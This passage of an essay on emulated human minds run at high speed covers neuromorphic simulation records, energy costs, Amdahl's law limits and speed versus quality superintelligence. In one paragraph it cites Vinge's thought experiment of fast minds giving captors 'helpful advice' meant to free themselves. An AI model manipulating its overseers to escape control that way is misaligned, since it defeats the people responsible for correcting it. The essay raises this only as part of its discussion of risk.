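Most of the speed records come from one benchmark, the cortical microcircuit model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 300 million synapses. Each neuron has about 3,900 synapses on average, a realistic number, which makes the model a hard test of how well a machine delivers spikes between neurons. At first, one second of activity took several minutes to compute.

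*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) traces what happened next. In 2018 the best conventional cluster ran 2.5 times slower than real time. SpiNNaker, a machine that links thousands of low-power processor cores through a network designed for spikes, ran 20 times slower than real time. According to *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, it could run in real time only with time steps of one millisecond, and the microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A year later, *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) reported reaching real time, or k = 1, by dividing the work differently among more of the same chips. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) reported running faster than real time on an ordinary compute node. By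 2023 a single gaming GPU had reached k = 3.7.

The next jump in speed required field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be reconfigured for one task. The IBM machine, built from FPGAs, ran the microcircuit at k = 4 in 2022. In *neuroAIx-Framework* (2023), Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues reached k = 20 with a cluster of 35 FPGA boards. Schöfmann and colleagues reported the current record, k = 22.7, in October 2026. They used four Graphcore IPUs, AI chips in which every core has its own fast memory. Their simulation is only about a tenth faster than the 2023 one, but their program is much easier to change.

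When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight chips instead of four, the simulation slowed to at most 15.6 times real time. At 22.7 times real time, the machine has 4.4 microseconds for each step, and a typical thread (one of many tasks running in parallel) handles fewer than three active synapses in that time. With so little work to divide, extra processors add more communication time than they save in computation.

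The same problem makes it hard to reach k = 100, the field's next goal, because each step would have to finish in one microsecond. According to Senk and colleagues, a message between two computers takes about half a microsecond on a modern network and 5 microseconds on an older one. One GPU program starts four separate jobs in each step, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds, which alone limits k to about 10. Senk and colleagues think k = 100 is plausible for FPGA designs built with smaller transistors, provided communication between chips is fast enough.

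### Fly brains

The microcircuit's wiring is random, drawn from measured probabilities. Models of the fruit fly brain use wiring from an actual animal and are small enough to fit on one GPU. On an ordinary processor, the fly-brain model runs 4.4 to 14 times slower than real time, depending on how active its neurons are. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes running the whole-brain model on 12 of Intel's event-driven Loihi 2 chips, where k ranged from about 1/6 when many neurons were active to about 18 when few were.

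The speed k of an emulation on such hardware would drop whenever more of the brain became active, unless its operators kept it fixed at the speed the machine could manage when the brain was most active.

Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, simulated the newly mapped nervous system of the male fly, with 25.6 million connections, on one low-cost FPGA. The simulation's average k was 1.15 when the model looked at images of handwritten digits and about 0.92 when the input was all white. The chip's own memory was slightly too small to hold the state of every neuron, and outside memory would have been almost seven times too slow, so Ye compressed each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24. The overall firing patterns hardly changed and the model recognised the digits as well as before, but only 42% of individual spikes exactly matched the uncompressed version.

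It is hard to judge how much that would matter in a person. Small errors grow in any model of this kind, and real brains are noisy too. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a proposed standard that accepts errors smaller than the brain's own variation from one trial to the next, but nobody has measured that variation across a human brain.

### Analog circuits

The fastest machine is BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University. Each of its neurons is an analog circuit whose voltage follows the same equation as the voltage of a simplified neuron. This voltage is the neuron's state, so no processor has to compute it step by step or fetch it from memory. With suitable components, the circuit charges and discharges thousands of times faster than a cell does. A network on one BrainScaleS wafer, a disc of silicon with 384 chips, runs at k = 10,000.

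Analog hardware this fast is limited in size and flexibility. Senk and colleagues report that only a scaled-down version of the microcircuit fits on the wafer. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full microcircuit would need more than 2,000 of the newer BrainScaleS-2 chips, each of which has 131,072 synapses, or 256 per neuron circuit. The circuits also fix the type of neuron, so adding another biological process to the model may require a new chip design. Unlike a digital simulation, an analog network also cannot wait for a spike that is late in coming from another wafer.

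### From these speeds to a human brain

The table lists the main results. Many of the papers give the inverse of k, which they call the real-time factor.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Machine | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sized network | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | one voltage per neuron, guessed wiring | 14,012 GPUs | 1/119 to 1/65 |
| Mouse cortex | almost 10 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments per neuron | Fugaku supercomputer | about 1/32 |
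| Fly brain | 140,000 | 50 million | one voltage per neuron, measured wiring | ordinary processor | 1/14 to 1/4.4 |
| Fly brain | 140,000 | 50 million | same | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 1/6 to 18 |
| Fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 25.6 million connections | same, reduced precision | 1 FPGA | 1.15 |
| Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | one voltage per neuron, random wiring | SpiNNaker | 1 |
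| Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | same | 1 GPU | 3.7 |
| Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | same | 35 FPGAs | 20 |
| Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | same | 4 IPUs | 22.7 |
| Scaled-down microcircuit | under 77,000 | under 300 million | analog circuits | BrainScaleS wafer | 10,000 |

None of these models is an emulation of a person, and the fast ones are tiny. The human brain has about 330,000 times as many synapses as the microcircuit. At four IPUs per microcircuit, storing all the brain's synapses would take about 1.3 million IPUs. These would have to exchange spikes over much longer distances than the eight-IPU system, which was already slower than the four-IPU one.

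The benchmark is also easier than an emulation would be. A simulated microcircuit passes if its firing statistics match the reference, and Senk and colleagues note that some of these statistics stay the same even when every synapse of a given type has the same weight. Some programs use this to save memory. An emulation could not, because much of what the woman in the thought experiment has learned lies in the differences between her synapses. She must also keep learning, so the machine has to rewrite weights as well as read them. Senk and colleagues say that this would slow even the microcircuit, and that larger models with changing synapses are still out of reach.

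Still, the results don't rule out the high values of k in the estimates for dedicated hardware. Those estimates assume a separate circuit for every neuron, while each GPU in the Fudan run simulated about six million neurons on average. BrainScaleS is the closest existing machine to this dedicated hardware, and it reaches the speeds such estimates predict, though only for a very small network. Each BrainScaleS-2 chip has 131,072 synapses, so simulating a human brain would take about 760 million chips. Zanichelli and colleagues think a large cluster of more conventional chips may be able to reach k = 1 in the not-too-distant future.

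Energy may be as hard a limit as speed. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike that reached a synapse, among the lowest figures for any digital machine. If 100 trillion synapses carried spikes at the microcircuit's average rate of about three a second, the emulation would draw roughly 4 megawatts at ordinary speed, 200,000 times the power of a brain and about 6,000 times the 700 watts estimated earlier from arithmetic alone. At k = 1,000 it would draw 4 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

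## What could one fast mind get done while the world around it stays slow?

Suppose someone supplies the hardware and power to run the woman in the thought experiment at k = 10,000. She would be what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, a mind that does what a human mind can do, but much faster. In *On the potential of superfast minds*, the blogger Milan quotes Bostrom's description of such a mind from the 2014 book. The emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. When a flesh-and-blood friend drops a teacup, the emulation watches it sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", with time to order a new cup, read a couple of papers and take a nap. At k = 1,000,000, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

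At k = 10,000, an uploaded mind would read a ten-hour book in 3.6 seconds. A four-hour afternoon would give it about 4.6 subjective years, roughly the length of a doctorate. At k = 1,000,000, an eight-hour day would give it about 910 years. These figures are about right for thinking.

The teacup falls too slowly in Bostrom's version. An object dropped from height h lands after √(2h/g) seconds, with g = 9.8 m/s². A fall from a table 75 centimetres high takes 0.39 seconds, or 65 subjective minutes. A fall from chest height, about 1.3 metres, takes just over half a second, or nearly an hour and a half of subjective time. The cup would have to start almost six metres up to fall for three subjective hours. The friend needs about a fifth of a second to react, so he would show no alarm for the first subjective half hour.

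Running an uploaded mind faster could let it write a thesis sooner, but would not speed up the world around it. Most work involves both thinking and waiting for outside events. A thesis that depends on a season of fieldwork would still take at least that season.

### What waiting does to a speed-up

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the relevant argument in 1967. He was discussing computers with many processors, but the arithmetic is the same when the part that speeds up is a person's thinking. Let p be the share of a task's ordinary duration that the woman spends thinking. If the whole task takes one day at ordinary speed, thinking takes p of a day and everything else takes 1 − p. Running her k times faster shrinks the thinking to p/k and leaves the rest alone. The task as a whole therefore speeds up by

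S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which no amount of speed can exceed.

| Share of the task that is waiting | S at k = 10 | S at k = 1,000 | S at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | about 1,000 |
| none | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If waiting takes up 10% of a task at ordinary human speed, a mind running a million times faster finishes only ten times sooner, and a mind running 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) does almost as well. The speed-up reaches half its maximum when thinking and waiting take equal time, which happens at k = p/(1 − p), where p is the share of the original time spent thinking. For this task, that is k = 9.

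The waits would also be very long for her. If a project takes a year at ordinary speed and a tenth of that is waiting, she would wait 36 days of outside time, or about 100,000 subjective years at k = 1,000,000. Her operators would presumably pause her or slow her down, if only to spare her the boredom. Pausing saves power but leaves the expensive hardware idle unless it runs someone else.

Amdahl's law treats p, the share of the work that can be sped up, as fixed, but a clever worker can raise it by thinking harder before each experiment so that she needs fewer of them, or by waiting on many things at once. Most of the disagreement about what a fast mind could achieve is about how much she could raise p.

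### Slow computers

Programming requires no lab work or construction, but Cannell, whose proposed memristor brain would run at k = 1,000,000, pointed out that a programmer's tools would not speed up with her. At that speed, a 1 GHz computer completes only a thousand cycles per subjective second. He estimated that compiling even a simple program, which means translating it into a form the machine can run, would take her a subjective year, or about 30 seconds outside. At k = 1,000, the same wait would last about eight subjective hours, so she could compile the program while she slept.

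She would also have trouble getting a picture on a screen. At k = 1,000,000, sixty images per subjective second is 60 million per outside second, which leaves a 1 GHz graphics chip about 17 cycles for each image. Adding chips helps only until every pixel has its own circuit, because the remaining steps have to happen in order. Cannell put the practical minimum at around a million cycles per image, so at 1 GHz she would see a new image about every 17 subjective minutes. One of his readers suggested skipping the screen and stimulating the parts of her visual cortex that represent "black" and "dog". Her operators could reach every simulated neuron, but they would first have to work out which ones to stimulate.

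Cannell concluded that the benefit of speed would vary widely across occupations. A fast mind would do best in work that needs a lot of abstract thought and little computing, such as philosophy, mathematics, linguistics, marketing and, above all, writing. At one book per subjective year, a writer at this speed would finish a book every 30 seconds, or about a million per calendar year. A reader who took five hours over the first book would finish it after she had written more than 500 others, so she could not learn from the response, and nearly all her books would go unread.

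Some of Cannell's readers thought he was too pessimistic about programming. One, who did scientific computing, guessed that waiting for the machine took up only 1% of development time. After Cannell pointed out that a single week-long run is already 1% of two years, the reader raised the guess to about 10%. Cannell, who worked in video games, estimated that he spent 10 to 30% of his day waiting. If waiting takes 10% of the time, Amdahl's law limits a faster mind to a ten-fold gain.

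The reader proposed working in batches. Their current game had more than a hundred separate items left to do, so a fast mind could write the code for all of them and compile everything together, making the waits overlap. The waiting per item would fall from 10% of its ordinary duration to 0.1%, and the gain would rise from 10 to about 1,000. Cannell objected that the fast mind would get her first result a subjective year after writing the code, when she had forgotten how it worked. The reader replied that she would have plenty of time to write immaculate documentation and learn the program again from scratch. They agreed that her first project should be a compiler that spreads its work over many chips. Even if it took her 100,000 subjective years, it would be ready in about five weeks of real time.

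Batching lets her finish more programs per day, but it doesn't remove the wait for any one of them. If a fault takes 40 attempts to fix, each depending on the result of the last, and each attempt takes 30 seconds to compile, the job takes at least 20 minutes however fast she thinks. More generally, a project with n dependent rounds and an outside wait of w in each takes at least n × w.

She can reduce n. With unlimited time to think, she could trace through a program by hand and catch most of the faults before running it. Programmers worked that way when computer time was scarce, and they managed with slow machines. ENIAC, completed in 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second. At k = 1,000,000, a modern chip would seem to her not much slower than that, and she could run thousands of them at once.

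In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects programmers in a world of emulations to favour software that runs in parallel and largely give up software whose steps have to run one after another. He also thinks a very fast individual or small team might spend whole subjective lifetimes on a single system.

### Seeing and moving

A fast mind that has to deal with physical objects runs into other limits. Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, has described how a sensor collects few photons in each subjective moment and how large machinery responds late to commands.

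At k = 1,000,000, a camera receives a millionth of the usual light per subjective second. A street in full sun would look about as dim as it does to us under a full moon, and an ordinary office would be darker than a moonless night. The picture would also be grainy, because photons arrive at random and a count of N photons is typically off by about √N. Suppose each pixel of a camera normally collects 10,000 photons in a thirtieth of a second, which gives a typical error of 1% in its brightness. At k = 10,000, it collects one photon in a subjective thirtieth of a second, and the image is mostly noise.

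A longer exposure would fix the noise with little blur, because the world is almost frozen, but she would wait more than five subjective minutes for each picture. A lens would have to be a hundred times wider to collect 10,000 times as much light. Brighter lamps work only for modest speedups. Giving a mind at k = 1,000,000 a daylight view would take about a gigawatt of light on every square metre, which would destroy whatever it fell on.

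Large animals already have to act despite long nerve delays. A nerve signal takes longer to travel from an elephant's spinal cord to its lower leg than a radio signal takes to reach the ground from an orbiting satellite. During a fast movement, signals from the leg arrive too late to be of much use, so the animal relies partly on prediction. The woman would be in a similar position if she controlled a full-sized robot, but she would have vastly more time to predict. At k = 10,000, an arm that takes half a second to reach across a table takes 83 subjective minutes. She could plan the movement in detail and would probably catch the teacup, but the arm still couldn't move faster than its motors allow.

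Hanson proposes giving a faster mind a smaller body. A limb a tenth as long, built of the same materials, can swing back and forth about ten times as often, so a body k times smaller than a person's moves at about the right pace for a mind k times faster. *The Age of Em* gives about a millimetre as the natural height for an emulation at k = 1,000. Gravity would seem weak to it. A person who falls from their own height hits the ground in about 0.6 seconds, while a body 1.7 millimetres tall takes about 0.019 seconds, which would feel like 19 seconds at k = 1,000. Wind would seem strong, because a small body has a lot of surface for its weight.

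Such a body could handle tiny parts very quickly, but it couldn't lift a brick. At k = 1,000,000 the matching body would be the size of a bacterium, and nobody knows how to build or precisely steer a body that small. Small bodies therefore help a fast mind most with work that can also be made small.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom also suggests that a fast mind could live in a virtual world, where objects could respond at her speed if the computers kept up. But a virtual laboratory can only produce results that follow from what its programmers put into it, and people have long disputed whether she could discover anything new that way.

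### Thinking without experiments

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the belief that enough intelligence can solve any technical problem quickly. He was writing about artificial intelligence and the prediction that the first machine smarter than people would transform the world within days. But he also objected to a remark that humans themselves could probably solve the hard problems "given hundreds of years to think about it". A fast emulation is a human with hundreds of years to think, so his argument applies directly to her.

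His main example is ageing. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Researchers have to get them from living organisms, whose cells work at a fixed pace, so the experiments take days, months or years. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He grants that computers can simulate an atom or a cell faster than the real thing, but somebody still has to test the simulation against the real thing, which runs at its own speed. He doesn't deny that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps a great deal, but he claims it would produce no instant discoveries.

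*Superintelligence 6*, another summary from the same reading group, states his point in a way that fits Amdahl's law, saying that processes slower than thought would soon hold up progress. A shorter restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, lists things science needs besides intelligence, including data, experience and the persistence to repeat an experiment until it works. Speed would supply the persistence, but not the data or the kind of experience that comes from handling real materials.

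In 2011, researchers in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and most physicists suspected a mistake. One cause turned out to be a badly connected cable. A fast mind could have listed a loose cable among thousands of possible faults, but someone would still have had to inspect the equipment to find it.

*Think Twice* (2013) gives the fullest answer, starting from the claim that people often fail to use what they already have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but none is known to have flown until 1783. Polished lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. Einstein worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office. If today's literature contains similar missed opportunities, someone with a thousand subjective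 years to read it would find many.

That seems right, but the examples are easier to see in hindsight. Someone in ancient Rome who thought of the microscope would still have had to learn to grind much better lenses by trial and error, at the pace of the outside world. *Think Twice* also argues that good thinkers need surprisingly little data, and cites a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of six by seven pixels. They had already seen many pictures of Napoleon, so the study shows how much prior data can add to a small amount of new data. That is not much help with the biology of ageing, where the prior data are missing.

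The second part of the reply, about the experiments themselves, is stronger. A fast mind could choose experiments better. If she spent a subjective decade designing each one, a handful might settle what would otherwise take dozens, which would reduce the number of rounds in n × w. She could also run many experiments at once. *Think Twice* describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. And some experiments get faster when they get smaller. One could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall of 55 metres takes 3.3 seconds, and a fall a million times shorter takes a thousandth as long.

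Shrinking an experiment to speed it up works well for materials, chemical reactions and electronics, where small samples behave much like large ones and respond quickly. It works badly for studying what happens to a whole animal over its lifetime, since even a small dish of cells ages no faster than a large one. *Think Twice* proposes artificial chemical networks that would imitate a cell's processes at higher speed, but biologists would have to check these against real cells, as Kelly says of simulations.

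Simulation also avoids less of the wait than it appears to. A reader of Kelly's essay argues that when a scientist has moved a large part of reality into a digital model, experimenting on the model is a kind of thinking. But the model runs on ordinary chips, so it is another of Cannell's slow computers and doesn't speed up when she does. At k = 1,000,000, a run that takes a day outside takes 2,700 subjective years. A simulation saves her time only if it runs much faster than the process it models, and she can trust it only where someone has already tested it.

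The Second World War gives a rough idea of how much research speeds up when researchers do everything they can to hurry. *Think Twice* credits those six years with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster than before. The guess is an impression, and work on several of those inventions began before the war. It suggests that experiments can be sped up more than Kelly implies, though three or four times is still far less than a thousand.

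### Mathematics, software, drugs and buildings

The share of time spent waiting varies so much between kinds of work that a single figure for a fast mind's productivity would mean little. In the table below, the 10% for software comes from Cannell's reader, and the other shares are only illustrative. They assume that nobody reorganises the work, except where the table mentions batches.

| Work | Share that is waiting | S at k = 1,000 | S at k = 1,000,000 |
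|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.01% | 910 | 9,900 |
| Software, a hundred items per batch | 0.1% | 530 | 1,000 |
| Software, one item at a time | 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| Developing a drug | 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Putting up a building | 80% | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Mathematics comes closest to Bostrom's picture. A proof that would take ten years of thought would take under four days at k = 1,000, and about five minutes at k = 1,000,000 if she needed nothing from outside. But if even one part in ten thousand of the work consists of waiting for lookups on a slow network or for calculations to finish, she loses nearly all of the million-fold advantage. Other mathematicians would then need months to check the proof, unless she wrote it in a form that a computer could verify.

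Drug development best supports Kelly's argument. If doctors want to know whether a treatment prevents heart attacks over five years, they have to follow patients for five years. Recruiting more patients can shorten a trial that only needs to count enough heart attacks, but not one that measures long-term effects. A fast mind would help most by choosing better drugs to test, though each would still have to go through trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and a mind that had spent subjective centuries studying the biology might avoid many of those failures if the existing data were good enough to predict them.

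Faster thinking can change more in construction. Engineers usually test concrete for its full strength 28 days after pouring, which is 77 subjective years at k = 1,000. A fast designer could avoid much of this wait by choosing prefabricated parts, though cranes and lorries would still move at their usual speed. *The Age of Em* predicts that emulations would put up buildings quickly from modular units.

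Hanson draws a similar conclusion for the whole economy. He expects an economy run by emulations to double every few weeks, but he calls it a myth that the speed of their minds would be a major cause. He attributes the growth mainly to factories being able to produce new workers as quickly as they produce other equipment.

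## Does speed alone make thinking better, or only quicker?

Even in work that needs nothing from the outside world, faster thinking helps the woman in the thought experiment only if she could have made progress by thinking for longer. If she could never have found a particular proof, however long she tried, thinking faster would only make her give up sooner.

Let q(t) be the chance that she solves a given problem within t hours of subjective time. After T hours on an outside clock, her chance of having solved it is

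q(k × T).

Raising k moves her along this curve faster but doesn't change its shape. For some problems q may rise to 100%, while for others it may level off at, say, 30%, or stay at zero. Much of the disagreement about whether a fast mind would be a better mind is about which of these shapes is common.

### A dog at high speed

The best-known argument against relying on speed comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called a human-level mind on faster hardware "weakly superhuman", but thought it could still be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

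Vinge wrote that "strong superhumanity" would take more than a faster clock, though he found it hard to say what it would be like. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At k = 10,000, those thousand years would pass in about five weeks. He added that the answer might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the computer scientist Toby Walsh made the same point in 2016, arguing that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks.

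Bostrom similarly distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. *Quality superintelligence*, a reference entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the second kind as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual example is the difference between people and other animals. Hutter (2012) observes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being any faster, even if nobody can say exactly what accounts for the difference.

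The dog example shows that speed alone doesn't let every mind do every task, but it doesn't show that any task is beyond people in the way chess is beyond dogs. A dog can't learn the rules of chess, so it can't begin to play, whereas the woman can read, calculate, write things down and learn new methods. A 1998 draft of a transhumanist *FAQ* on superintelligence said that some people think there could be minds no human brain could match at any speed, and that the line between weak and strong superintelligence may not be clear-cut.

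The dispute is partly about how to define intelligence. Bostrom asked on a mailing list in 1997 whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if sped up enough. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that it would if intelligence means computation per second, but not by his own definition of smartness. He defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious and what it can invent or understand, neither of which a faster clock improves.

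### Inside and outside a fast society

Suppose a society of emulations lives in a virtual world, and its operators double the speed of both the people and the world. Hutter points out that the inhabitants couldn't tell, because their thoughts and surroundings would stay in step. They would notice only if they could see the physical world, where everything would appear to move at half its former pace. The people outside would seem slower, but no less intelligent. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, makes the general point that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. Something has sped up only if more of it happens relative to something else, or if it now happens before something it used to follow.

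Outsiders would see more of a difference. At k = 1,000 an emulation's day takes 86 seconds, and a conversation is over before an outsider can follow a word. Outsiders could record it and play it back slowly, and they would see people of ordinary ability having ordinary conversations, though one outside year of recordings would take a thousand years to watch. Hutter expects the fast society to become incomprehensible to outsiders before long and eventually to look like noise, partly because well-compressed data looks random. The compression argument is weak, since anyone who has the compression method can undo it. A better reason is that a society a thousand years ahead would have its own sciences and languages, and outsiders would need years of study to follow it. A medieval scholar would have the same trouble with a modern physics paper, even though he and the physicist are the same kind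 of creature.

If the woman alone is sped up, she gains time relative to everything she has to deal with. In Hutter's analysis, she becomes more reflective but less well informed, because she can think longer about each observation but receives fewer of them per subjective hour. Her decisions should improve when measured against the outside clock. He suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

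Could speed lead to intelligence indirectly? Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, separates two processes that people often run together. In an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more intelligent one. In a speed explosion, minds of fixed ability design faster processors, move onto them, and finish the next design sooner. Hutter quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the workers run on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. After n doublings the time elapsed is

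2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years,

so in this idealised story all the doublings, however many there are, fit into four years. The story leaves out the factories and the physical limits on k. Even if it were true to the letter, no designer in it would ever become any cleverer. Each doubling still takes two subjective years of the same sort of work. Speed would therefore bring an intelligence explosion forward only if someone could already design a better mind, given time.

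### Answers that come in time

Getting the same answer sooner can still determine whether it is useful. Sandberg's examples include car airbags, whose electronics have 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash begins to determine whether to inflate them. A correct result after a second would be too late. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them, and a weather forecast that takes years to compute is useless until a faster computer can produce it in hours. Faster reactions also help keep a boat steady, because a helmsman who reacts too late oversteers and makes it swing from side to side.

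In each of these cases, a gradual increase in speed leads to a sudden change in what is possible, and the same would be true for a fast mind. If a city has ten hours to stop a chemical leak, and the answer needs ten years of engineering, nobody at ordinary speed can help. At k = 10,000 the woman has more than eleven subjective years, but she still has to find an answer that the city can carry out in what remains of the ten hours.

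A human lifetime is another deadline. People can pass a problem on to their successors, but each successor has to spend years learning what the last one knew. No one at ordinary speed can take on a problem that needs one person to follow a line of thought for 500 years. An upload running at k = 1,000 could do it in six months of outside time, if she stayed sane and interested for all 500 years she experienced.

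Speed can also make up for some differences in the quality of thinking. Programmers know how to prove that code is correct, but this takes so long that they usually fix the faults later instead. A reader in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion imagines a mind that would see the faults at once, using a special module for understanding code, comparable to the human visual system. The woman has no such module, but she has time to do the proofs, so her programs might look just as good from outside.

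This works only where the amount of work stays manageable. If she has to open a lock by trying every code, each extra digit multiplies the work by ten, so a million-fold speed-up lets her handle only six more digits in the same outside time. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so if she searches every line, running at k = 1,000,000 takes her less than four half-moves deeper, which is less than two moves by each player.

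A better method can help far more than extra speed. Another reader of *Superintelligence 5* compares two procedures for handling n items, one whose steps grow as n² and one whose steps grow as n log n. For a million items, the first takes a trillion steps and the second about 20 million. The better procedure is equivalent to a 50,000-fold speed-up, and its advantage increases with the number of items. A third reader says that ten per cent more speed makes every task about ten per cent quicker, while a better method can suddenly turn particular tasks from hopeless to easy. The woman may use her extra years to look for better methods, but whether she finds them depends again on the shape of q.

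### A person with enough paper

The most ambitious claim for speed is that q eventually reaches certainty for every problem that has an answer. The physicist David Deutsch argues for something close to this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reprints the passage. He is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

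Deutsch argues that if brains are too slow or have too little memory, people can get help from computers, as they have long done from pencil and paper. If no such aid could solve the problem, then in Deutsch's view Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. On this view a person is a "universal explainer", and other intelligent beings can differ from people only in speed and memory. There would then be no quality superintelligence in the strict sense, and a human emulation with enough speed and storage could understand whatever any mind could.

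A result from the theory of computation seems to support him. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. He showed that one such machine, called a universal machine, can carry out any computation that the others can. Bostrom noted in his 1997 message that a person of normal intelligence could do the same with enough scrap paper, time and patience.

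One objection is that people make too many mistakes. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* who once imitated a Turing machine in class thinks that even a massive team would struggle. Another reader replies that repetition corrects errors. If someone gets one step in twenty wrong, doing each step three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%, and doing it five times cuts it to about 0.1%. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, so repetition doesn't help someone who has misunderstood the rule.

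The amount of work is a much bigger obstacle, because universality in Turing's sense places no limit on how long a computation may take. By the estimate used earlier for power consumption, a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the woman worked out by hand what a cleverer mind of that size would think, at one operation per subjective second, each second of its thought would take her about 32 million subjective years, or about 32 outside years at k = 1,000,000.

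When she had finished, she might not understand the result. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese notes so well that the people outside take him for a fluent speaker. A critic in the discussion of Deutsch similarly says that with an endless notebook he could probably compute a certain gigantic number, but that this would have little to do with being able to form opinions about it, relate it to other things he knows, or put it in a different form. Another critic recalls that at kindergarten age he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it and couldn't have worked out a rule again if he forgot it.

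Deutsch's defenders correctly reply that he doesn't equate computing with explaining. He treats the ability to explain as a separate kind of universality, one that humans acquired in a single jump. But then Turing's result no longer supports him, and he needs other evidence that people can explain everything. The second step of his argument is also too hasty. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't grasp it, and there might likewise be explanations that some other mind could understand but a human brain couldn't.

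Working memory is one example of how this could happen. People can keep about four or five items in mind at once, and running the same brain faster doesn't change that number. She can write down as many items as she likes, but she can still compare only a few at a time in her head. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* guesses that the brain has this limit because the work of comparing items grows steeply with their number. If understanding something means trying its parts in every possible order, five items have 120 orders and nine have 362,880. At k = 3,000, she could work through nine items in about the outside time an ordinary person needs for five, provided that going through the orders one by one works as well as having all nine in mind at once. It probably does for checking a list of conditions, but nobody knows whether it does for suddenly noticing how nine things fit together.

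People can work around the limit by learning. A chess master sees a castled king and its pawns as one item, where a beginner sees five pieces. With subjective decades to study, the woman could pack far more into each item than she can now. This is probably the best reason to expect long thought to improve a mind's abilities as well as its output. The dog couldn't improve this way, because it can't study books or take notes.

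### Problems closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some problems will stay out of reach regardless of speed. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys may be able to grasp properties that rats can't, and we may be able to grasp some that monkeys can't. He sees no reason why any species should be able to grasp them all.

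His main example is how brains produce consciousness. He accepts that some property of the brain explains it, and that the property isn't magical. But looking inward shows us only our experiences, and studying the brain from outside shows us only cells and signals. If these are our only ways to look for the property and neither can reveal it, we will never find it, and q would stay at zero even after a thousand more years of trying.

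Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals fails because a monkey that can't grasp the answer to a question about electrons can't understand the question either. People understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it, and language lets them form an unlimited number of new questions. McGinn may still be right that understanding a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand its answer. Many schoolchildren understand what Fermat's last theorem claims, but few people can follow its proof.

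McGinn's argument is stronger as a warning than as a proof about consciousness. Scientists have often discovered things they can't perceive or introspect, such as electrons, by guessing at a theory and testing its consequences. McGinn argues that this method can't get from the brain to experience, but ruling out the routes people have thought of so far doesn't rule out others. A commenter in the Deutsch discussion points out that if humans can't think of something, all they can do is notice that they are confused. Ten thousand subjective years of failure therefore wouldn't show whether a problem is beyond human minds or just takes them eleven thousand years to solve.

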